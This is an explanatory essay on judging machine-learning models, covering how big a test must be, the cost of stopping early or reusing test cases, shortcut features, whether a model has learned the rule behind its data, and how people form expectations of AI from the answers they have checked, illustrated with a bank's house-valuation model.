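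NIST's *Confidence intervals*, from the US standards agency, works through a factory example in which 13% of 200 sampled items were defective and the requirement was at most 10%. The lower limit on the true rate was 9.6%, so the sample did not show that the factory was breaking the requirement. It did not show that the factory was meeting it either, since the same formula puts the upper limit at about 17%. A bank deciding whether to trust a model should ask for evidence that the model meets the bank's 5% standard, so it should compare the upper limit on the error rate with that figure.

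To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, the bank can accept no errors in 59 sales, at most one in 100, or at most 12 in 400. The model that got 95 out of 100 right would fail, even though its score matches the target. Small tests can also reject good models. A model with a true error rate of 3% would pass the 100-sale test only 19% of the time and the 400-sale test 58% of the time.

*Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) advises working out the minimum number of test cases before collecting any data. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley finds that many studies testing medical models on new data are too small to give reliable answers, and proposes calculating the number needed for the particular model and setting instead of using rules of thumb.

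### Stopping when the score looks good

Stopping a test as soon as the score seems good enough can save time, but it makes the bank more likely to accept a model that isn't accurate enough. Suppose the bank uses a simpler rule than the one above and accepts the model if it scores at least 95%, but the model's true accuracy is only 90%. If the bank waits until it has tested 100 sales, the model has about a 6% chance of being accepted. If the bank checks the score after every 20 of those sales and stops the first time it is 95% or better, the chance rises to about 45%. Most of that comes from the first check, because a model with 90% accuracy has a 39% chance of getting at least 19 of the first 20 sales right.

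The same thing happens with public leaderboards, which rank AI models by score and which people consult during testing. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals for a model's rank keep their stated error rate only if they are computed once, after a number of questions fixed in advance. People who recompute them as results arrive, and stop when the results look decisive, will be wrong more often than the stated rate.

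The simplest remedy is to choose the number of sales beforehand and stick to it. Where each check is expensive, the tester can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals built to hold at every sample size at once. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) develops one for language model tests, so that an evaluator can check the uncertainty after each question and stop when it is small enough. At any given sample size, such an interval is generally wider than an ordinary one because it has to allow for repeated looks at the results. If the bank's rule allows 12 errors in 400 sales, the tester can also safely stop at the thirteenth error, since the model has already failed.

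### Using the same cases again

Keeping the best of 20 settings, or of 20 wordings of a chatbot's instructions, can inflate a score considerably. If all 20 versions are truly 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best score on the bank's 100 sales will average about 95%. Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same houses, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the bank cannot tell how much smaller from those 100 sales. The chosen version suits the peculiarities of the test cases as well as the task itself, which is called overfitting.

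People can pass such peculiarities back to a model without noticing. In *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) had a model predict the star ratings of kitchen products from the words in customers' reviews. The model had only 500 reviews to learn from, so the team asked people to rate the relevance of 70 words and phrases using sliders. Of the 45 participants whose answers they analysed, 23 had sliders that started at zero and 22 had sliders that started at the model's own estimates from the 500 reviews.

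The second group's answers followed the model's estimates more closely, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.33. Feeding those answers back as independent knowledge counted the evidence in the 500 reviews twice. On 4,649 new reviews, the average squared error was 1.835 without human help and 1.744 with the second group's answers. When the team estimated how much the displayed numbers had influenced each person and removed that influence, the error fell to 1.705, and predictions improved for all 22 participants. Double counting had lost roughly 30% of the improvement their knowledge could have brought.

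The experiment measured the reuse of training data in a much simpler model than today's chatbots. Daee and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that a separate set of test cases has the same problem once people adjust the model in response to the results, because the test cases have in effect become more training data. The argument applies equally to rewriting a prompt after reading a list of failures.

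Homeyer and colleagues conclude that a tester may use a test set only once, on the finished system. If the model fails on the sales that the bank has set aside and the vendor repairs the software, the bank therefore needs new sales for the next test.

### Stretching a few checked cases

Sometimes the bank wants to know an average across many houses rather than an error rate. Say it holds mortgages on 10,000 homes and wants their average value. It could pay for 100 appraisals and ignore the model, which is sound but imprecise. It could also average the model's 10,000 estimates, which is precise but wrong if the model tends to guess high. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two. The idea is to take the model's average and subtract the average error found in the checked cases:

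corrected average = (average estimate over the N unchecked cases) − (average of estimate minus reference answer over the n checked cases)

The 95% interval around it is

± 1.96 × √(s²ₑ/n + s²ₘ/N)

where sₑ is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the model's errors on the checked cases, and sₘ is the standard deviation of its estimates.

Suppose the bank appraises 100 homes chosen at random and has the model value 10,000 others. The model's average for the 10,000 is $320,000. On the 100 appraised homes, its estimates are $8,000 too high on average, so the corrected figure is $312,000. If the errors have a standard deviation of $25,000 and the estimates have one of $95,000, the margin is 1.96 × √(25,000²/100 + 95,000²/10,000), or about $5,200. If home values have a standard deviation of $100,000, the margin from the 100 appraisals alone would be $19,600. Reducing it to $5,200 without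 the model would take about 1,400 appraisals.

The gain comes from the model's errors varying much less than house prices do. The method works even if the model is badly biased, because the checked cases reveal the bias. But if the model's errors vary widely, the interval can be wider than one from the appraisals alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a version of the method that adapts to the quality of the predictions.

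*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* cites work by Krsteski and colleagues in which estimates for a whole population had a bias of 24% to 86% when they were based on simulated survey respondents alone. Correcting the estimates with a small sample of real people reduced the bias to below 5%.

The basic method requires that the checked and unchecked homes be drawn at random from the same population, and that the developer did not train the model on the checked ones. If the bank appraises only the homes that are easiest to visit, it will subtract the wrong error. The result is also only an average. Subtracting $8,000 from every estimate would leave the farmhouses about as badly priced as before, and a loan officer valuing one house would still not know whether the model's estimate was accurate.

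## Why success on known cases may not carry over to open ones

Suppose the bank tests 400 of last year's sales, none of which the developer used in training, and the model prices 380 of them within 10%. A loan officer then enters a house that has not sold and gets an estimate of $310,000. Anyone who relies on that estimate because of the test is making an argument, even if they never spell it out:

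1. The model was right on 95% of the known cases.
2. The reference answers were sound, the model had not seen them, and the sample was large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation.
3. The new house resembles the known cases in whatever drives the model's errors.
4. Therefore the model is probably right about the new house.

The bank can check the first two premises with the methods already described. The third, the resemblance premise, may be false even after a flawless test. The bank cannot check it in the same way because the new house has no known price to compare with the model's estimate.

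The resemblance that matters is in whatever causes the model's errors. If every tested house had a white door and the new one has a red door, the difference hardly matters unless the model uses door colour. Two houses that look alike to an appraiser may still differ in something the model depends on, such as a single word in the listing. Ideally the bank would have a list of what causes the errors, but even the developer is unlikely to have one.

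Open cases can also involve a different task from the known ones. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, distinguishes a model's performance on new data from its performance on a new task, and warns that success at one task may have little bearing on another. A bank would be changing the task if it used its price estimates to decide how much fire insurance a house needs. Insurance has to cover rebuilding, and a cottage in a fashionable village may cost far less to rebuild than to buy.

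### When the mix of cases changes

Resemblance can fail simply because hard cases become more common, as in the earlier example of rural lending. Suppose the model is right on 98% of ordinary houses and 70% of unusual ones, and ordinary houses made up 95% of last year's sales. Its score on those sales is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%

If half of the bank's open cases are unusual, the model will be right on only

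0.50 × 98% + 0.50 × 70% = 84%

The software is the same, but the error rate has more than quadrupled, from 3.4% to 16%. The drop in accuracy equals the rise in the share of unusual houses multiplied by the accuracy gap between the two groups, or 0.45 × 28 = 12.6 percentage points. The bank can use the same arithmetic to set a warning level. If it needs 95% accuracy, the model will miss that target once unusual houses exceed 3/28 of the cases, or about 11%.

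Open cases may well be more unusual than known ones. When a model values houses, for example, most of the known cases come from the types of house that sell frequently, but staff who can value an ordinary bungalow in their heads may use the software mainly for houses that puzzle them.

Reweighting the results for the new mix of houses will not help if the relationship between a house's description and its price changes, which can happen even if the mix stays the same. Suppose the county's largest employer closes and prices fall by 15%. A house that would have sold for $300,000 now sells for $255,000, so if the model still estimates $300,000, its estimate is almost 18% too high. Weather models have a related problem with record-breaking extremes, which past data hardly cover.

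### What scientists assume when they calibrate an instrument

Scientists faced this problem long before machine learning, whenever they used a new instrument to measure something nobody had measured before. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, writes that one way they justify believing the readings is to check that the instrument reproduces known phenomena. Hydrogen gives off light at a set of known wavelengths called the Balmer series, so a physicist with a new spectrometer (a device that separates light by wavelength) can look at hydrogen first. In Franklin's view, seeing the Balmer series strengthens the physicist's belief that the spectrometer works and that its results for other substances are correct. If the series doesn't appear, the physicist has good reason to doubt those other results.

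Sometimes a known signal appears inside an unknown one. Experimenters studying organic molecules could not always prepare pure samples, so they had to put some in an oil paste. They expected the oil's known spectrum to overlap with the sample's, and seeing it gave them confidence in the rest of the measurement. Franklin doesn't think any of these strategies, alone or combined, guarantees a correct result.

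A harder case is the search for free quarks, particles with one third or two thirds of an electron's charge. The physicist Morpurgo's apparatus at first measured charges of every size, although experiments since the early twentieth century had found that charge comes in whole units. After Morpurgo moved two plates further apart, it measured only whole units. Franklin holds that the apparatus deserved trust only once it could reproduce the known measurements. Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of science, instead emphasises that Morpurgo kept adjusting it until the results fitted a theory Morpurgo was willing to accept. Software vendors do something similar when they tune a model until it reproduces last year's prices. A match reached by tuning is weaker evidence than one that appears at the first attempt.

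The sociologist Harry Collins raised a more general objection, which he called the experimenters' regress. A good apparatus is one that gives correct results, but when the phenomenon is new, the only way to learn the correct result is to use a good apparatus. Calibration may not solve this problem. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, quotes Collins's example of a new voltmeter calibrated with known voltages. The procedure assumes that an unknown voltage will act on the meter as the known ones did. Collins calls this "so slight an assumption as hardly to be worthy of the name", but thinks such assumptions matter much more in controversial science.

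Collins's main example is the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed to have detected gravitational waves. Six other experiments found none. The critics checked their detectors by injecting pulses of known energy, which their equipment picked up. Weber's equipment and method of analysis together could not detect the pulses. Collins points out that one could still dispute whether such a pulse mimics a gravitational wave. He thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing to accept the pulses as a calibration.

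Franklin argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that Weber's case is unusual. In most experiments the calibration signal is clearly a suitable stand-in, and where there is doubt, physicists put considerable effort into showing that it is. Franklin also answers that the critics had much more evidence than calibration. They exchanged data and programs, ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data, and still found nothing. Weber had also admitted a programming error, and had reported simultaneous signals from two detectors whose data were recorded four hours apart. Franklin concludes that physicists made a reasoned judgment, though they followed no formal rule.

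Collins replies that he never called the critics irrational. In a 2016 publication with Franklin, he accepts that criteria like Franklin's are necessary but says they are not sufficient in deep disputes. He and Franklin seem to disagree mostly about how often there is serious doubt that the calibration signal resembles the real one.

Success on known cases is less certain to carry over to open ones for machine-learning models than for most laboratory instruments. A physicist can predict from theory how a spectrometer's optics will act on every wavelength, but a bank has no comparable theory to show that its property-valuation software treats a water mill the way it treats a bungalow.

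### Why a match with past data does not verify a model

Earth scientists have argued about this problem in numerical models, which use physical equations to simulate processes such as groundwater flow. Regulators may rely on such a model to decide whether a waste site will stay safe for centuries. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that matching past measurements does not make such a model "verified". The reasoning would be that a correct model matches the data, this model matches the data, and so this model is correct, a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. They illustrate it with someone who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. Finding that person at home does not prove it is raining, because they might have stayed in to work on a sunny day.

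Different models can match the same data, and a faulty one can match because its errors cancel out. Suppose the bank's software adds $40,000 too much for a large plot and subtracts $40,000 too much for an old building. If every large plot in last year's sales had an old building, and no small plot did, the estimates would look excellent. But the estimate for a new house on a large plot would be $40,000 too high.

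Holding back some of the data for testing does not guarantee that a model will work on new cases. Hydrologists sometimes tune a model on one part of their measurements and "verify" it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually fits the held-back data poorly and is then tuned further, so those data are no longer a fair test. Even a model that passes may fail later, because an input error too small to notice over decades of measurements can grow large over centuries, and the natural system may change.

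They dispute the claim that a model is true, but a bank could use a false model if it priced houses well. They also accept that matching observations can support a model, and that the support grows with the number and diversity of the observations, which is useful guidance for choosing known cases. A hundred sales spread evenly over ten kinds of house are better evidence of how a model will perform on an eleventh kind than a hundred bungalow sales are, although ten sales of each kind are too few to measure its accuracy on that kind. Their warning that past agreement does not guarantee equal performance in future still applies fully to the bank, and they expected many artificial intelligence models to have the same limits.

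### Right answers from the wrong features

A model can also do well on known cases by using a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the available data but does not reliably accompany it elsewhere. About a decade ago, researchers deliberately trained a classifier to use a shortcut when telling wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier labeled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

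The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the researchers highlighted the parts of each picture that had most influenced the answer, only three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

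Another of the team's experiments is more worrying because nobody introduced the fault deliberately. A classifier learned to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, partly from authors' names and details in the message headers. The team trained a second version on data with many of these clues removed, then tested both versions on held-out posts and on web pages about the same two subjects.

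| Classifier | Accuracy on unseen posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| With misleading clues removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The web pages were divided equally between the two subjects, so guessing would have scored 50%. Anyone who chose the classifier that was more accurate on the posts would have picked the one that did little better than guessing on the web pages.

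Medical models have the same weakness. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues of models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Models with top test scores often relied on features specific to a hospital, such as the presence of medical devices. The chest drains discussed earlier, which made collapsed lungs easier to detect, are a similar clue.

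Collecting more known cases from the same source will not expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works on those cases too. The tester needs cases in which the clue points to the wrong answer, such as huskies in snow or untreated patients. Finding them requires either some idea of what the clue might be or known cases from a very different source.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a problem broader than any particular shortcut. They asked whether a model that predicts well has learned the rule behind its data, and they chose planetary orbits because the rule is known. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, so their positions could be predicted very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with laws of motion and gravity that also apply to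 many other problems.

The team trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on the positions of simulated planets orbiting suns, recorded at regular intervals. The model learned to predict the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen, so it would have passed an ordinary test on known cases.

Vafa and colleagues then used what they call an inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some patterns rather than others when a few examples leave several possibilities open. The probe has four steps:

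1. Choose a theory and use it to assign a state to every input. For orbiting bodies, Newton's theory describes the state by their masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on the state.
3. Adapt the model to each dataset separately, and collect its predictions for other inputs.
4. Check whether inputs with the same state tend to get the same prediction, and whether inputs with different states tend to get different ones.

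When the answers are yes or no, the last step produces two scores: the share of same-state pairs that get matching predictions and the share of different-state pairs that get different predictions. Both are necessary because a model that always answered yes would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

The orbit model showed little bias towards Newton's mechanics. The team also gave it a more direct test by training it further on a small set of examples of the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, the strength of that force is

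F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model's predicted forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that described them, they got a nonsensical law, and a different one for each portion of the data. In the board game Othello, models that predicted moves tended to respond to which moves were legal next, rather than to the full position on the board.

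Someone who only wants to know where a planet will be next month could still use the orbit predictions, since these results do not make them wrong. But the model's success at predicting orbits did not carry over to a related task, which makes Collins's worry concrete. If a model uses a patchwork of rules, its accuracy where one rule applies is poor evidence of its accuracy where another does. Vafa and colleagues also found that models that did better on the probe did better after further training on new tasks that depended on the underlying rule.

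*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the model's design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion symbols, the model had only a rough internal map of space, in which a circular orbit broke up into fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, it had little chance of learning a force that depends on distance.

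Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They added noise to the training sequences so that small errors would not build up, and varied how much of a planet's past the model could use. With a long history, the model fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, it formed internal representations of Newton's forces. Newton's mechanics needs only a short history because, over a small time step,

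next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now relative to the sun.

A model that continues ellipses and one that calculates forces can both predict a planet's ordinary orbits well, so a tester could not distinguish them using those orbits alone. If a second star came close, however, the planet would leave its ellipse. The first model would then predict the wrong path, while the second would at least have the right basis for its prediction.

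### Can behaviour alone justify trust?

Shen argues that being able to run a model at will, without seeing inside it, is both necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it, whereas the orbit study seems to favour looking inside first. Shen defines trusting a model as expecting it to do a specified job on specified kinds of input. Whether it does that job depends entirely on its outputs, and anyone who can run the model on any input can collect evidence about them, so looking inside is unnecessary. It is also usually insufficient, because reading a complicated program seldom settles what the program will do, which is why programmers run tests as well. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, then gradually stop.

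Reliabilism, a family of theories about knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands that process. Most people are justified in believing what they see, though few could explain how vision works. By the same reasoning, a loan officer could be justified in believing an estimate from a model that is usually right.

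How reliable an estimate seems depends on how we describe the process that produced it. Suppose a model that prices houses correctly 95% of the time is used to price a converted water mill. We can describe the process as pricing houses, which has a 95% success rate, or as pricing converted mills, which has no track record. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem. Applying the 95% rate to the mill assumes that it resembles the houses in the ways that affect the model's accuracy.

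Shen's claim of sufficiency has a similar gap. The bank can run the model on the mill and get an estimate, but it can't tell whether the estimate is right. Shen distinguishes estimation, where testers can measure performance on samples of the cases they care about, from inference, where they have to reason from other evidence. Shen recommends estimation where possible, but the bank can only use inference for open cases like the mill. Shen also concedes that judging a model by its behaviour can take enormous effort.

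Biecek and colleagues argue for studying a model's mechanisms as well as its test scores. They write that scores show whether a model performs but not why it succeeds or fails, and that closer analysis can detect shortcuts that don't show up in the scores. Boyd describes a parallel from the philosopher Eran Tal's work on measurement. A technician can calibrate a caliper, a tool for measuring width, by matching its readings to blocks of known size. A more accurate method also accounts for what affects the reading, such as the object's temperature and surface roughness. A technician who understands the effect of temperature can correct for a warm object even if all the test blocks were cool.

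Explanations of a learned model are rarely that dependable. Shen points out that they can misrepresent what the model does, so the user must also decide whether to trust the explanation. In experiments that Shen cites, people relied too heavily on models whose workings they could see, and were worse at correcting those models' mistakes.

Evidence about how a model works is much better for showing that the model is bad than for showing that it is good. Shen gives the example of an image classifier that recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it. Anyone who discovers this has strong reason to expect errors on pictures of sauce without a spoon. Finding that a model uses sensible features is far less reassuring, because it can still combine them badly. The bank should therefore decide how much to rely on the model mainly by how it behaves in tests, and use whatever it can learn about the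 model's workings to find houses for which the test results may not hold.

### Predicting success one case at a time

An overall score implies the same chance of success on every case, whether it is a bungalow or a mill. It is more precise to predict the model's success on each new case from that case's demands. For a question to a chatbot, these might include the number of reasoning steps and how obscure the necessary facts are. This method needs a record of success or failure on each test item, which published averages don't include. Biecek and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Jiang and colleagues argue that such item-level data are essential for rigorous evaluation. Shen suggests that a second machine-learning model could estimate the first one's chance of success, but warns that it may not combine very different kinds of evidence well.

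The bank could start with something much simpler. Suppose it gives each sold house one point for each of five difficulties: few comparable sales nearby, a building over a century old, a very large plot, partly commercial use, and missing details in the description. It then fits a curve of the kind examiners use to relate a question's difficulty to the chance of a correct answer. If d is the number of points, the result might be

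chance of an acceptable estimate = 1 / (1 + e^(d − 4))

The curve gives a 98% chance that the estimate is acceptable for a house with no points, 88% for one with two and 73% for one with three. The bank should check the curve on fresh sales. If the curve is accurate, about 88% of the estimates for two-point houses should be acceptable.

The mill has all five points, and the formula gives it a 27% chance. If no house in the test had more than three points, the 27% is an extrapolation, and the true chance could be much higher or lower. The method also assumes that houses with the same points are equally hard for the model, which is a more specific form of the resemblance premise.

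In this form, though, the bank can partly test it. It can fit the curve without any lakeside cottages, predict how often the model will price them acceptably, and check that prediction against the cottages' actual sale prices. It can then do the same for farmhouses and new flats. If the predictions hold up for each kind left out, the bank has some direct evidence that its results carry over to kinds of house it did not use. If they fail for the farmhouses, it has even less reason to believe the figure for the mill.

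## How people generalise from the answers they have checked

Most people who try out a model form an impression of it rather than fitting a curve to the results. A loan officer who has watched software price six houses, for example, guesses how well it will price the seventh and acts on that guess. Researchers have studied such impressions by showing people some of a model's answers and asking what they expect from it next. People often reason about the model much as they would about another person, which misleads them when what is hard for the model differs from what is hard for a person.

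### What an easy mistake suggests about a person

A teacher can learn a lot from one answer by taking into account how hard the question was. Suppose strong students solve 98% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while weak students solve 88% and 12%. A new student is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the student fails an easy problem, the chance that they are strong falls from 50% to 2/(2 + 12), or 14%. The same calculation for the other possible results gives:

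| Result of one problem | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 14% |
| Fails a hard problem | 36% |
| Solves an easy problem | 53% |
| Solves a hard problem | 81% |

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this way of reasoning the ability model. In this model, each person has a single level of ability in a subject, and each task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty, and the most informative results are failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones. Most modern standardised tests score students with models of this kind.

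To apply the ability model to a machine, people need to know what the machine finds difficult. They seldom do, so they substitute what people find difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, and write it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the model = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the model

Here λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). The less someone knows about how a model works, the more sensible it is to judge difficulty by what people find hard, and Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether projection is an error. Projection does harm when what is hard for people differs from what is hard for the model. Suppose the bank's software badly misprices a new bungalow, which any appraiser could value, because its data lack the new estate's ZIP code. An officer who reasons like the teacher will conclude that the software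 is hopeless with old manor houses, although the missing ZIP code does not affect their valuations.

### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

To measure projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which human difficulty was a poor guide to a model's performance. They took 414 multiple-choice problems, ranging from fourth-grade to high-school level, from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics. They defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong, using about 40 adults per problem. In August 2023, they gave each problem once to ChatGPT, which then ran on the language model GPT-3.5. It solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed about one in five whether people found the problems easy or hard.

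Next, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of ten problems, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants first tried each problem themselves, and they could earn a bonus for accurate predictions. The instructions did not mention difficulty, and neither group knew about the other.

| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success of a person | 85% | 30% |
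| Predicted success of ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
| Actual success of ChatGPT | about 80% | about 80% |

The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its true score. People therefore had a roughly accurate idea of how often it failed, but they misjudged which questions it would fail on, and they need to know that to judge when to rely on it.

The second part of the experiment examined how people change their estimates after seeing one result. The analysis covered 809 people who judged ChatGPT and 231 who judged a person. Each participant estimated the chance of success on a very hard problem. They then learned whether ChatGPT or the person had solved a different problem, which was either very easy or very hard for people, and estimated the chance of success on the first problem again.

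People's expectations changed as the ability model predicts. A success raised expectations of ChatGPT more when the problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more when it was easy. By the study's estimates, expectations were higher when the revealed problem was very hard than when it was very easy, by about 13 percentage points after a success and about 5 after a failure. People made similar but somewhat larger adjustments when judging another person. Those adjustments made sense for a person, but ChatGPT's results were almost unrelated to how hard the problems were for humans.

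GPT-3.5's pattern of errors no longer matters much, because the model is several generations old and the leading models of 2026 rarely fail at school mathematics. The finding about people could remain relevant, since they will keep using models whose errors they cannot foresee. But the participants made their predictions in December 2023, when chatbots were new to many of them, and their habits may have changed since.

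### Handing over everything or nothing

Projection also affects which tasks people give to a model. Suppose a firm uses a machine-learning model only for tasks its staff find hard, and it beats them. Under the ability model, the firm concludes that it is abler than the staff and should also beat them on easy tasks, so the firm hands those over too. If it had lost, the firm would have given all the work back to the staff. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under full projection a firm never settles on dividing the work, even where that is the most profitable choice. Not using the model at all is always a stable outcome, because a firm that never uses it never sees results that might persuade it to start.

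To test part of this, they had participants make 60 decisions about who should solve a mathematics problem, a random person or an AI system. After each decision, participants learned whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were "blue", mostly from lower grades, and people solved 78% of them. The other half were "green", mostly from high school, and people solved 23%. The AI system solved 66% of each, so the best plan was to use people for blue problems and the AI for green ones. Everyone then made a final choice for ten more problems of each colour.

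One group saw the AI system presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group saw a "black box", which the instructions described without referring to humans.

| Final choice | "Morgan" (59 people) | "Black box" (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| AI for green problems only (best) | 55% | 73% |

After 30 problems of each colour, a third of the Morgan group still gave the AI the problems that people did better. Presenting the AI neutrally roughly halved that share. It also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference between the groups remained after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for those expectations.

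These figures warrant some caution because they come from a second, smaller sample. In the first, with 150 and 159 people, the neutral presentation also reduced over-adoption but did not make people more likely to choose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that participants had misjudged which colour people found harder, so in the second sample the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". Participants also had little reason to work hard at distinguishing the best plan from using the AI for everything, since on the final 20 problems the best plan would yield 14.4 correct answers on average and using the AI for everything 13.2.

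### Useless answers that look absurd

People also project their own sense of which things are alike onto a model. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the parent's and returns its answer, which a person has already checked. When Dewey fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily mishear the question as one about installing a car seat than as one about baby food.

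The researchers picked five pairs of failures from real conversations. Each pair involved the same question in different words. Other parents had rated the two answers equally useless, but had rated one misunderstanding much more reasonable than the other. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were the more reasonable of their pairs for 451 parents and the less reasonable for the other 454.

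Both groups of parents lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy after seeing failures, but the drop was 80% larger in the group that saw the stranger failures, and the drop in trust was 75% larger. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of that group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the second. This last result is the weakest of the four because it compares only about 6 people with 15.

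Both groups were judging the same chatbot, and users found most of its answers very useful, so strange mistakes were a poor reason to think less of it. Such mistakes may even be safer than plausible ones. A parent who asked about car seats will notice at once that the answer is about baby food, but a plausible misunderstanding can go unnoticed.

In an interview with Zaino (2025) in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux explained that two wordings of a question can look equivalent to people and still lead a chatbot to different answers. Someone who has checked the answer to one wording may wrongly believe that the check covers the others.

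### From one answer to a different question

People who use a chatbot for many purposes have to decide whether a good answer about physics is evidence that it will also answer well about law. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured such inferences across 79 kinds of task, from academic subjects to puzzles designed to be hard for language models. They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which people form expectations about a model's other answers from one they have seen.

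Each participant first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. The survey then showed how the model had answered another question, and the participant could revise the estimate. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people kept their original estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained a small language model called BERT to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 responses in all.

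People's inferences were fairly predictable. On 492 new pairs, BERT scored 0.81 at distinguishing the pairs that changed people's minds from those that did not, where guessing would score 0.5. A rule based only on whether the observed answer was right scored 0.60. BERT's predictions also suggest that wrong answers change minds more often than right ones. In one example, seeing a model fail a basic question about colour changes what people expect of it on a complex chemistry question, but seeing it answer the colour question correctly has little effect. The ability model would predict the same.

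Vafa and colleagues then asked whether better models are safer when used by people who reason this way. In one example, they imagined two models. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries A sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, so every answer is right. A user who sees B succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus gives it all three subjects, and if the questions are evenly divided, a third of the answers are wrong.

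To look for this effect in real models, they scored eight of them on pairs of questions, using BERT to estimate what a person would expect after seeing one answer. If b is the expected chance that the next answer is right, the score for a pair is

b if the answer is right, and α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

They then scaled the total to lie between 0 and 1. The number α sets how much wrong answers matter. With α = 1, which suits someone who would use a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. With α = 99, which suits someone who insists on 99% confidence, the order reversed, with Alpaca first at 0.392 and GPT-4 last at 0.379.

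The explanation is similar to the calculus example. A more capable model gives more right answers, which raise people's expectations, so they are less prepared for the errors that remain. But the evidence for a reversal is weak. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about the questions a model gets wrong. That confidence was slightly over 60% for both models and differed by only a percentage point or two. These figures are also BERT's estimates, since nobody asked people about these pairs. The scaling also removes the effect of how many errors a model makes, so a model that errs half as often can get a worse score and still do less damage in total.

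### Expecting a machine to be equally good at everything

The ability model allows one level of ability per subject, but people may see more structure. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose human and AI partners with similar accuracy on each topic. Two-thirds of participants learned the real scores after every set.

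People who never learned the scores expected an AI partner to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, but a human partner only 0.8 more. Feedback narrowed the gap, but near the end people still rated accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate human ones.

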